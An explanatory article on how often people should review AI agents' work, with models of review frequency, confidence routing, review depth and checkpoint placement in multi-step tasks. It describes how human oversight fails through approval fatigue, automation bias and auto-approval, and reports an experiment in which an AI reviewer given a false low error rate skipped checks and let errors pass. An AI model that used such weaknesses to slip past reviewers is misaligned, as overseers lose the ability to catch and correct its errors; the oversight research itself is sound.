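# How often people should check AI work: setting and adjusting human checkpoints

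## What a human checkpoint is and how its frequency can be wrong

Organisations that let AI systems write, decide or act for them usually keep people in the process to catch mistakes. Researchers and regulators call this human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when they need to reduce a risk. A human checkpoint is a form of oversight in which a person must approve, correct or reject an AI output or action at a set point in a workflow. Too many checkpoints stall the work and wear out the reviewers, while too few let errors through.

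Microsoft's Procurement Agent, for example, is an AI agent for purchasing, meaning software built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps. According to Microsoft's *Follow up on purchase orders by using the Procurement Agent (production-ready preview)*, the agent searches for orders that a vendor has not confirmed or has not delivered on time, picks an address, drafts an email and places the draft on a page where the purchaser can edit and send it. The agent can also read the vendor's reply, classify it as a confirmation, a requested change, a rejection or something else, and propose an update to the order.

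Suppose a purchaser has a thousand of these emails to send. She could check at every step that the order is late, that the address is right, that the draft gives the right date, and later that the agent has understood the reply. That makes four decisions per order, and the agent may then save her little work. She could instead read only each finished draft before it goes out, which is how the product works by default. Or an administrator could switch on automatic sending, and she could read one sent email in ten. In its FAQ on the agent, Microsoft advises customers to switch on automatic sending only after reviewing drafts "over a long period". Microsoft does not specify how long, or how many bad drafts would be too many.

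### Four forms of check

*Approval before an action* means the AI must wait for a person to agree before it takes a particular action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use, reads files without asking but by default needs permission to edit them, run a command or fetch something from the network. This example comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

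*Confirmation in the middle of a task* is meant to catch mistakes before they spoil later work. Even if no single step is dangerous, a mistake at step three can spoil steps four to thirty. Zhou, Roy and colleagues study this form in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), where the agent stops at chosen points and the user reviews the work so far. Some products ask the user to approve the agent's plan before any step runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to spare users a prompt at each step.

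*Review of the finished output* is the familiar kind of checkpoint. When Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent products, most ran the whole task without asking for confirmation. Seven of the eight people in their preliminary study disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the whole run was wasted because the result was so far from what they had wanted, and that an earlier stop would have given them a chance to explain.

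*Audit of a sample afterwards* differs from the other three because work doesn't pause for it, so strictly it is a check but not a checkpoint. An audit cannot recall a sent email, but it can reveal that the agent has been using an outdated address for a month, so that someone can fix it. Gaube and colleagues separate these two jobs into real-time oversight, which stops or changes a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs together and leads to a redesign or retraining.

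IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and at the third, only at critical steps or failures. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of this and more. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found technology companies using it for people who prompt an assistant, people who take over at key moments and people who review the final work. Taking over is easy to confuse with checking. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent stopped so that a user could type in payment details, but typing them in did not involve checking whether the agent's work up to that point was any good.

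### Which outputs, how many, how thoroughly

"How often should a person check?" sounds like one question, but the purchaser has three things to settle.

She has to choose which emails to read. If she reads a tenth of them, she could pick a random tenth, every order above a certain value, or whatever arrives on Monday morning, and these choices would catch quite different mistakes. Gaube and colleagues allow for monitoring that is continuous, scheduled or conditional on some event. A common approach sorts tasks into risk tiers. Tasks in the same tier get the same checking rule because their errors are similarly harmful and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one version for agents, in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides about the rest. A dangerous action can still go through unchecked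 if it is wrongly sorted as low-risk.

She also has to choose how many emails to read. The review share, *s*, is the fraction of outputs that a person checks. It is 1 if she reads all thousand emails and 0.2 if she reads two hundred.

She also has to decide how closely to check each email. She can skim the text, or she can open the order and compare the dates, quantities and address. The choice matters in this product because, if the agent groups emails by vendor and the vendor's record has no priority or primary address, the agent picks one of the listed addresses arbitrarily. The text of the draft will look fine even if the address is wrong.

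Designers can make a thorough check harder without changing the number of checks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, the most common prompts in agent products show a raw command on a single line, while prompts for file edits and whole plans show more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a full view of the action would sometimes not be enough, because the information a reviewer needs may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out.

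### The four outcomes of a check

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as what psychologists call a signal detection task, which means picking out a signal, here an error, from a noisy background. The output is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either rejects or approves it, so a check has four possible outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for the purchaser's thousand emails, using invented but plausible figures. She reads every draft, and 50 of them are wrong.

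| | She rejects it | She approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft (50) | Error caught: 40 | Error missed: 10 |
| Correct draft (950) | Correct output rejected: 19 | Correct output approved: 931 |

Most of the vocabulary of checking comes out of these four cells. The error rate, *q*, is the fraction of AI outputs that are wrong before any check, here 50 in 1,000 or 5%; for a single step of a longer task, 1 − *q* is the chance that the step succeeds. The hit rate, *h*, is the fraction of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects when she sees them, here 40 in 50 or 80%. The false rejection rate, *a*, is the fraction of correct outputs that she rejects, here 19 in 950 or 2%. The rejection rate, *r*, is the fraction of all reviewed outputs that she rejects, rightly or wrongly:

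*r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*a*

With these figures, *r* is 5.9%. Some sources call it the override rate, and IMDA counts modified outputs in it as well as refused ones. That seems sensible, because a purchaser who changes the date before pressing Send has rejected the draft as the agent wrote it. Since *r* depends on both the quality of the AI's work and the reviewer's behaviour, a low value can come from good drafts or from a purchaser who has stopped reading them.

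An escaped error is a wrong output that passes into use, because nobody checked it or because the reviewer missed it. If the purchaser picks emails at random, and reads them before they go out, then escaped errors as a fraction of all outputs come to

*q*(1 − *sh*)

When she reads everything, 10 errors escape. When she reads a random fifth, she sees about 10 of the 50 wrong drafts and catches 8, so 42 escape. Only checks made before use count towards *s*, because any errors found in an audit of sent emails have already escaped.

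*q* and *h* are hard to measure. *q* depends on what counts as wrong, which is easier to judge for a delivery date than for a tone of voice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against. *h* is even harder to measure because the ordinary record doesn't show the errors a reviewer missed. One way around this is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

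### Over-checking and under-checking

Over-checking is checking that does more harm than the errors it prevents would. At two minutes a draft, the purchaser spends about 33 hours on her thousand emails and catches 40 errors, or 50 minutes per error. If a wrong email typically takes ten minutes and an apology to fix, she would do better not to check. Checking also delays emails that chase late deliveries, and she rewrites 19 drafts that had nothing wrong with them. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, a participant said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

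Under-checking is checking so little that the harm from missed errors outweighs the effort of checking more. Errors tend to grow in a chain of tasks. For example, an agent might mistake a delivered order for a late one and write to the vendor. The puzzled vendor promises to send the goods, the agent reads the reply as a confirmation, and a second consignment arrives, though each message looks reasonable by itself. Other errors may be impossible to reverse, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale, but it still wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

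There are good reasons to think that *h* changes when *s* does. If it does, choosing how often to check is more than a simple trade-off between safety and speed.

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of the company's coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure.

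Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. It differs from fatigue, though the two often occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people in settings such as aviation overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its advice when it is wrong. They may miss signs of a problem or think the system knows better. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to answer for the result. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) it is the only psychological bias the Act names. Because automation bias can affect even the first check of the day, while fatigue builds up over many requests, cutting the number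 of requests may relieve fatigue without reducing the bias.

By the same formula, more checking can let more errors through if attention falls. If the purchaser reads half of the emails and catches 80% of the errors she sees, 30 of the 50 errors escape. If her manager then tells her to read them all, and she tires and catches only 30%, 35 errors escape. She is both over-checking and under-checking, because she reads twice as much and more errors escape. Reading all the emails would have helped only if she had still caught more than 40% of the errors. These numbers are invented, but a proportional fall this large is plausible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

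People can also switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users choose a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise get hundreds of prompts per session. Their *s* is then zero in practice, even though the product is supposed to ask about each risky action.

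Checking less often also carries a risk. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation" argument that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to step in when it fails. If they are right, a purchaser who reads only an occasional email may slowly lose the knowledge of orders and vendors that made her a good reviewer. They wrote a position paper, and the evidence on AI agents is still early, but the mechanism is plausible. It would mean that *h* can fall with too little checking as well as with too much.

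### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models show what follows from given values of *q*, *h* and the costs, often including consequences that intuition misses. Their results are only as good as those values. For example, a model that holds *h* fixed tends to overestimate how many checks are needed when people's attention declines.

Experiments can measure *h* directly, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. They can also compare schedules. After presenting their model, Zhou and colleagues ran a study in which 48 people supervised agents, and intermediate confirmation cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking at the end. A common doubt about experiments is whether people behave the same way at work. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers were not risking their own code, and the company was arguing for its own automated alternative.

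Workplace records are more realistic than experiments. They show how long reviews take and how much reviewers approve. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. But these records seldom show which approvals were mistakes.

Rules and official guidance set out what organisations must do or what an authority thinks prudent, but they don't establish whether those measures work. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Case reports are the best source on how a particular check failed, including the exact wording of a prompt that someone approved without proper scrutiny, but they are a poor source on how often checks fail because people rarely report the ones that work.

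## Models of how many outputs to check and how thoroughly

The purchaser's thousand emails suit a simple model because a mistake in one, such as a wrong date, does not affect the others. For independent outputs like these, whether to check depends on what one check costs and how much it saves on average. In a task with many dependent steps, an early mistake spoils later work, which changes the calculation.

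### The break-even rule

Suppose a check takes *t* minutes. The output is wrong with probability *q*, and if it is wrong the reviewer notices with probability *h*. Noticing saves *L* minutes, where *L* is the cost of letting the error through minus the cost of fixing it at the checkpoint. A check therefore saves *qhL* minutes on average, and it is worth making when

*qhL* > *t*

If 5% of the agent's draft emails contain an error and the purchaser catches 80% of those errors, she spends 50 minutes on two-minute checks for each error she catches. That is too long if a wrong email takes ten minutes to fix. But if a wrong email typically leads to a duplicate shipment that takes a day to send back, the same checks are worthwhile, and she should read all the drafts.

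False rejections add to the time spent on checking. If she rewrites 2% of the correct drafts and wastes five minutes on each, this adds about 0.1 minutes per check. A caught error then has to save 52 minutes instead of 50 to justify the checking, which is a negligible difference. If she rewrote 20% of the correct drafts, a caught error would have to save 74 minutes.

Rearranging the rule gives a break-even error rate, *t*/(*hL*), above which checking saves more time than it takes. If a caught error saves 100 minutes, the purchaser's break-even rate is 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. Because the hit rate, *h*, is in the denominator, halving it doubles the error rate needed to justify a reviewer's time. Evidence that reviewers miss many errors is therefore a reason to help them catch more, or even to check less, but a poor reason to add more checks of the same kind.

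*L* is the hardest number to estimate. In a blog post on the manufacturing version of this formula, Baudin (2017) calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but adds that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The purchaser has the same problem, since a vendor who receives two muddled emails may ignore the third. But she only needs to know whether a wrong email does more than 50 minutes' worth of harm, and for many tasks the answer is obvious.

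### Deming's all-or-none rule

Now suppose that every email has the same error rate and that the purchaser's hit rate stays the same however many she reads. If she reads a share *s* of the emails, then compared with reading none, her average cost per email changes by

*s*(*t* − *qhL*)

The part in brackets does not contain *s*, so every extra check helps or hurts by the same amount. She should read all of the emails if checking helps and none if it doesn't. Reading one in ten as a compromise would produce only a tenth of the possible benefit or a tenth of the possible waste.

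The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming set out this rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it, a factory should compare the fraction of incoming parts that are defective with *k*₁/*k*₂, where *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and *k*₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The factory should inspect every part if the fraction is above that ratio and none if it is below. This is the break-even rule for an inspector who never misses a defect, so *h* is 1 and drops out of the formula.

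One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were defective. Only 0.015% were, and the company wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. His other example is a department store where checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking every transaction would save money if more than one in 2,000 were wrong. One in 1,000 was wrong, so the store did best to check them all.

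Two conditions of Deming's rule fit factories better than offices. The factory must test the final product before it leaves, and a defective part must always make the product fail. Every missed defect then leads to a repair bill, so the factory knows *k*₂. Nobody runs a final test on an email, so an error may surface months later in another department or never surface at all.

The rule also needs a known error rate, which an organisation that has just installed an AI agent doesn't have. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, show that an inspector who knows the defect rate of a batch should inspect either every item or none. If she doesn't know the rate, she should inspect one item at a time and decide after each whether to continue, based on the number of defects so far. She soon stops and sends out the rest if she has found few defects, and keeps going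 if she has found many. Checking part of a batch now makes sense because each check can catch an error and also gives her information about the remaining items. It can even be worth checking an item that is probably fine, because finding a defect would change what she does with all the others.

Error rates can also drift. Deming's rule applies to a process in statistical control, meaning one whose defects vary by chance around a steady average, so SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is steady. An AI agent can become less reliable even if the firm using it hasn't changed it, for instance when the provider updates the underlying model or the purchaser's firm takes on vendors with incomplete records. A firm that stopped checking when the error rate was 1% would have no way to notice a rise to 6%.

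The result also fails if attention falls as the workload grows, as it did for the purchaser whose hit rate dropped from 80% to 30% when she had to read every email instead of half. If each caught error saves 100 minutes, reading half the emails takes 1,000 minutes and saves 2,000. Reading all of them takes 2,000 and saves 1,500, which is worse than reading none. The best share to review is then somewhere between none and all, and a calculation with a fixed *h* would give the wrong answer.

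### Routing by confidence

Most batches contain outputs with different error rates. Suppose that 900 of the purchaser's drafts are routine and 1% of them are wrong, while the other 100 go to vendors with no primary address on file and 41% of them are wrong. The average error rate is still 5%. If a caught error saves 100 minutes, a purchaser who knows only the average should read every draft. She catches 40 errors and saves a net 2,000 minutes. If she can tell the two groups apart, she should apply the break-even rate of 2.5% to each and read only the 100 doubtful drafts. She then catches about 33 errors in 200 minutes of reading and saves a net 3,080 minutes or so. She misses about 17 errors instead of 10, but saves 18 hours more than she would by reading every draft.

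To do this she needs to estimate each draft's chance of error. A missing address is one clue, and the AI system's own confidence in its answer is another. Confidence routing means accepting outputs above some level of confidence and sending the rest to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, credit the optimal rule for such decisions to Chow, whose reject option lets a classifier withhold an answer instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, the classifier should withhold its answer when the chance of error exceeds the cost of withholding divided by the cost of an error. This is the same as the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer. Later researchers studied this trade-off as "selective prediction", in which a system answers some cases and abstains on others. Work on "learning to defer" also considers the person or system that receives the case, so the choice depends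 on who would do better with it. Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models.

The rule needs calibrated confidence scores, meaning that outputs with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. With a break-even error rate of 2.5%, the purchaser should let through any draft with a stated confidence above 97.5%. If the agent writes "99%" on drafts that are right only 90% of the time, the purchaser lets them all through unread, although their error rate is 10%, four times the break-even rate.

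If a reviewer checks a sample and finds that drafts scored "99%" are right only 90% of the time, she can correct for this by moving the threshold for review. But moving the threshold won't help if the wrong drafts have the same scores as the right ones. An agent that writes "95%" on every draft and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help her choose which drafts to check. Good routing needs scores that are lower for doubtful outputs than for sound ones, and either calibration or enough checked examples to set the threshold.

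### Two systems with nearly equal accuracy

READY is a method developed at Scale AI for deciding whether a company can rely on an agent for a particular job, and how much human review the job would need. The test case was an audit of hospital records, in which an agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent returns one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) and its confidence as a percentage.

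Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, aiming five points above the target accuracy, and then tested the same threshold on the other half. At a target of 76%, a system qualified only if the lower confidence bound on the combined accuracy of the AI and its reviewers was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 alone gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 60% with GPT-5.4, compared with 50% by chance. The published figures imply that the verdicts accepted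 without review were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

Neither signal is strong, but both saved work. On the same assumptions, choosing cases at random would have meant reviewing nearly half of them for either system.

Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the confidence ranking (−0.12). A company that picks an agent by its accuracy score therefore learns little about how useful the agent's confidence will be for choosing which cases to check.

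The ten-point gap in review still deserves some caution because no person reviewed any of these cases. The calculation assumes that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly, however hard the cases are, though Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases an agent is least sure of may be harder for people too. They also calculate the minimum reviewer accuracy each model would need to qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. Because the assumed reviewers are right 90% of the time, no amount of checking could raise the combined accuracy above 90%.

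Stated confidence also clusters at a few values, which limits the choice of thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different values, and no threshold between them met the target, so it could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better ranking, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 could also come from where their thresholds fell. Comparing systems over a range of targets is therefore fairer than comparing them at one.

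### How long to spend on one output

So far, every check has taken a fixed two minutes. But the purchaser also chooses how long to look, and her hit rate depends on that choice. Lijo (2026) models this in *Counting the Bandages*, an October preprint by an independent researcher. It has not been peer reviewed, but the mathematics is short enough to check by hand. Much of the mathematics comes from search theory, which Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s.

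If a draft contains an error, the model gives the chance of finding it within *V* minutes as

*h* = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, then five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors, ten minutes catch 86% and fifteen catch 95%. Each minute finds the same fraction of the errors that remain, so later minutes find fewer.

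The reviewer can now apply the break-even rule to the next minute instead of the whole check. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft has an error she hasn't found is *q* exp(−*V*/κ). If there is one, she finds it at a rate of 1/κ per minute. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing it now, so *c* − *R* is the *L* of the earlier rule. Another minute is worth spending as long as

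*q* exp(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ > 1

So she should stop when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The time this takes is

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

If *q* is already below *q*† before she starts, she shouldn't check at all.

If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error causes a loss of 600 minutes, then *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows what a reviewer who knows the true error rate should do.

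| Error rate before checking | Checking time per draft | Hit rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, checking time drops from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, but surprisingly, just as many errors escape (last column). The reviewer always stops at the same level of remaining doubt and reaches it sooner with a better AI, so the whole improvement goes into saving time. Fewer errors escape only once the AI's error rate falls below *q*† and she stops checking altogether. It would take a few hundred clean audits to show that the rate had fallen that low.

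Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape. Suppose displaying the order beside the draft on the email page halved κ to 2.5 minutes. At a 10% error rate, the purchaser would spend 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and about 4 errors per thousand drafts would escape instead of 8.5. For an organisation that already checks everything, a better review page could therefore improve quality more than a better model. Higher stakes also lower *q*†, but by making her check for longer.

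Review time can also limit how much time AI saves. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, where experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If someone reviewed every output at that pace, even an AI that worked instantly and never made a mistake would make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

### Why over-trust costs more than under-trust

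The table is for a reviewer who knows the error rate. Suppose the rate is 10% but she believes it is 1%. She checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, which saves 11.5 minutes. But 8.5% of her drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%, and she loses an average of 45 minutes per draft to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

Now suppose she makes the opposite mistake and believes that every draft contains an error. She checks each draft for 11.5 minutes too long. In that extra time she catches most of the errors that would have escaped, which saves 4.5 minutes per draft, so her net loss is 7 minutes. She loses almost five times as much when she makes the same tenfold mistake by trusting the AI too much, because a reviewer finds most of the errors in the early minutes of a check, and a reviewer who trusts too much skips those minutes.

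If a reviewer believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, but still checks a little, she loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. Her review times don't include this loss, so a manager who looks only at review speed would see the over-trusting reviewer as the best on the team.

This pattern may also appear in human data. Lijo re-analyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time, while those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or they may have known it could be wrong but checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo says the published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

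That second explanation points to a weakness in the model, which assumes that the reviewer gives full weight to the harm from an error that gets through. If the warehouse has to deal with the duplicate consignment, she may check less than the firm would like. The model also allows at most one important error per draft and no false rejections.

Some of its results depend on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo uses curves on which the chance of finding a remaining error rises or falls as the check goes on, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors no longer stays constant. The number of escaped errors also varies if the reviewer stops at the first error she finds. With the same costs, escapes are then 0.60% at an error rate of 30% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. For any detection curve,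 though, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who knows it.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions in 540 sessions with AI agents. In the main tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a financial brief with nine figures for three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

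In the test of over-trust, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors escaped. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Using the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false assurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief in escaped errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the whole effect came from making fewer lookups.

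The experiment used a single reviewer model on one kind of task, with only 40 briefs in each arm of the over-trust comparison. It did not test people, who get tired and are rarely told in writing how serious a mistake would be.

It also only partly supports the model. The reviewer checked more when it was told a higher error rate, but the increase was not gradual. When Lijo told it the true rate, 96% of its reviews made either no lookups or all nine, and the switch came between error rates of 2% and 5%. That looks much more like Deming's rule than like a checking time that grows with the logarithm of the error rate. Yet a partial check would have been useful, because a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors. The model also predicts a constant trickle of missed errors, which could not appear here because nine lookups caught every error.

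Lijo also tried giving the reviewer the same false 3% figure with a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error.

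## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

The purchaser's thousand emails were independent, but suppose she gives the agent one job with ten steps that build on one another. The agent reads a vendor's message, works out the new delivery date, updates the order, moves the warehouse booking, reschedules the payment and so on. If it mistakes 4 November for 11 November at the second step, it books the warehouse for the wrong day and moves the payment to match. Every later step may then be wrong, even if the agent carries it out competently.

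In a chain like this, the later the purchaser checks, the more work it takes to find and fix an error. If she checks after the second step, she sees the wrong date at once and the agent repeats one step. If she checks after the tenth, she has to look through the whole job to find where the error began, and the agent has to repeat nine steps. She therefore has to decide where to check as well as how much.

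Errors also accumulate. If each step is wrong with probability *q*, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so an agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a ten-step job without an error only 60% of the time. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 sums, each of which used the previous answer. The model got about 4.9% of single steps wrong, which predicts that 45% of the chains would be entirely correct, and 51 of 100 were.

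### Saving a computation at intervals

People who run supercomputers have a similar problem. A program that runs for days on thousands of processors will sometimes crash, so it saves its state at intervals and restarts from the last save. Computer scientists call each save a "checkpoint", although no person reviews it. Each save takes time, but the longer the program goes between saves, the more work it may have to repeat after a crash.

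The standard answer is the Young–Daly formula. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give a short derivation. Let a save take *C* minutes, let crashes come every μ minutes on average, and let the program work for *W* minutes between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*W* of the time. A crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *W*/2 minutes of work, so crashes take up a fraction *W*/(2μ). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

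*W* = √(2μ*C*)

If a save takes 5 minutes and the machine crashes every 1,000 minutes, the program should save every 100 minutes. It then spends about 5% of its time on saving and loses another 5% to crashes. The best interval grows with the square root of the time between crashes, so if crashes become four times rarer, the interval only doubles.

Checking an AI agent's work for errors is like saving progress in case of a crash. The analogy is useful, but the two differ in several ways, so the same formula can't be applied unchanged.

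The first is that an agent's mistake, unlike a crash, usually isn't obvious. It is more like what engineers call a silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory that corrupts a result while the program keeps running. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that are detected only when the program runs a verification. If the program verifies at the end of each stretch of work, it loses the whole stretch to an error, instead of the half it would lose on average to a crash. The 2 then drops out of the formula, and the best interval is shorter by a factor of about 1.4.

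Zhao and colleagues derive the equivalent rule for AI agents. If a check takes as much work as *c* steps of the agent's task and errors are rare, total work is lowest with a check roughly every √(*c*/*q*) steps, where *q* is the chance of an error at each step. They tested several intervals on their chains of sums, using a program that never made a mistake as the checker. The best interval was 4 steps when a check took as much work as one step, 8 when it took as much as four, and 16 when it took as much as sixteen, as they had predicted.

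Human checks also differ from saves in that they take longer after a longer stretch of work, because the person has to read everything since the last check. A save takes about the same time however long the program has been running. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time a check takes is fully proportional to the length of the stretch, waiting saves nothing and it is best to check after every step. Waiting is worthwhile only when part of the time is fixed. The purchaser, for example, has to drop what she is doing, open the job and remember what it was about, whether she then reads two steps or ten.

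Recovery is different too, because a crashed program reloads its last save and carries on, while a person has to find the agent's faulty step and explain what was wrong with it. But the agent may not have to repeat every later step. A wrong delivery date makes the warehouse booking wrong but doesn't affect a search for the vendor's phone number. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes programs that repeat only the work that depended on a failed task, and leaves open whether the Young–Daly formula is accurate for them. A model that assumes the agent must redo every later step will overestimate how much work has to be redone after a late check.

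### What people do when an agent goes wrong

Zhou and colleagues based their model for AI agents on a preliminary study of how people handle mistakes. Eight people each supervised five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They used the agents Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. They checked every step of the first task, but only the end result of the other four.

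Most of them worked in the same order. They checked whether the result was what they wanted (confirmation). If it wasn't, they read from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). Then they told the agent what to change (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from that step on (redo). Confirmation occurred in all 40 runs, diagnosis in 35 and correction in 33.

In five runs, however, the participant failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which the agent picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which may not have been a mistake. In the other three, participants saw that the game had gone wrong but missed the first error because they expected the agent to correct it later. Two experienced players skipped to the key moments of the game instead of reading from the start. In two of the invoice runs, people found it easier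 to download the spreadsheet and fix it themselves.

### The expected time of a schedule

The model represents these four stages as a sum. It assumes that every step is either right or wrong, that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, and that checking a step always shows whether it is right. So once the user has confirmed that a step is right, she doesn't need to check any earlier ones.

Suppose she has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and her next check comes after step *j*. Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and let *V*(*i*) be that time if she chooses the best *j*. When each stage takes the same time at every step,

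*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × diagnose + correct + (*j* − *m* + 1) × redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

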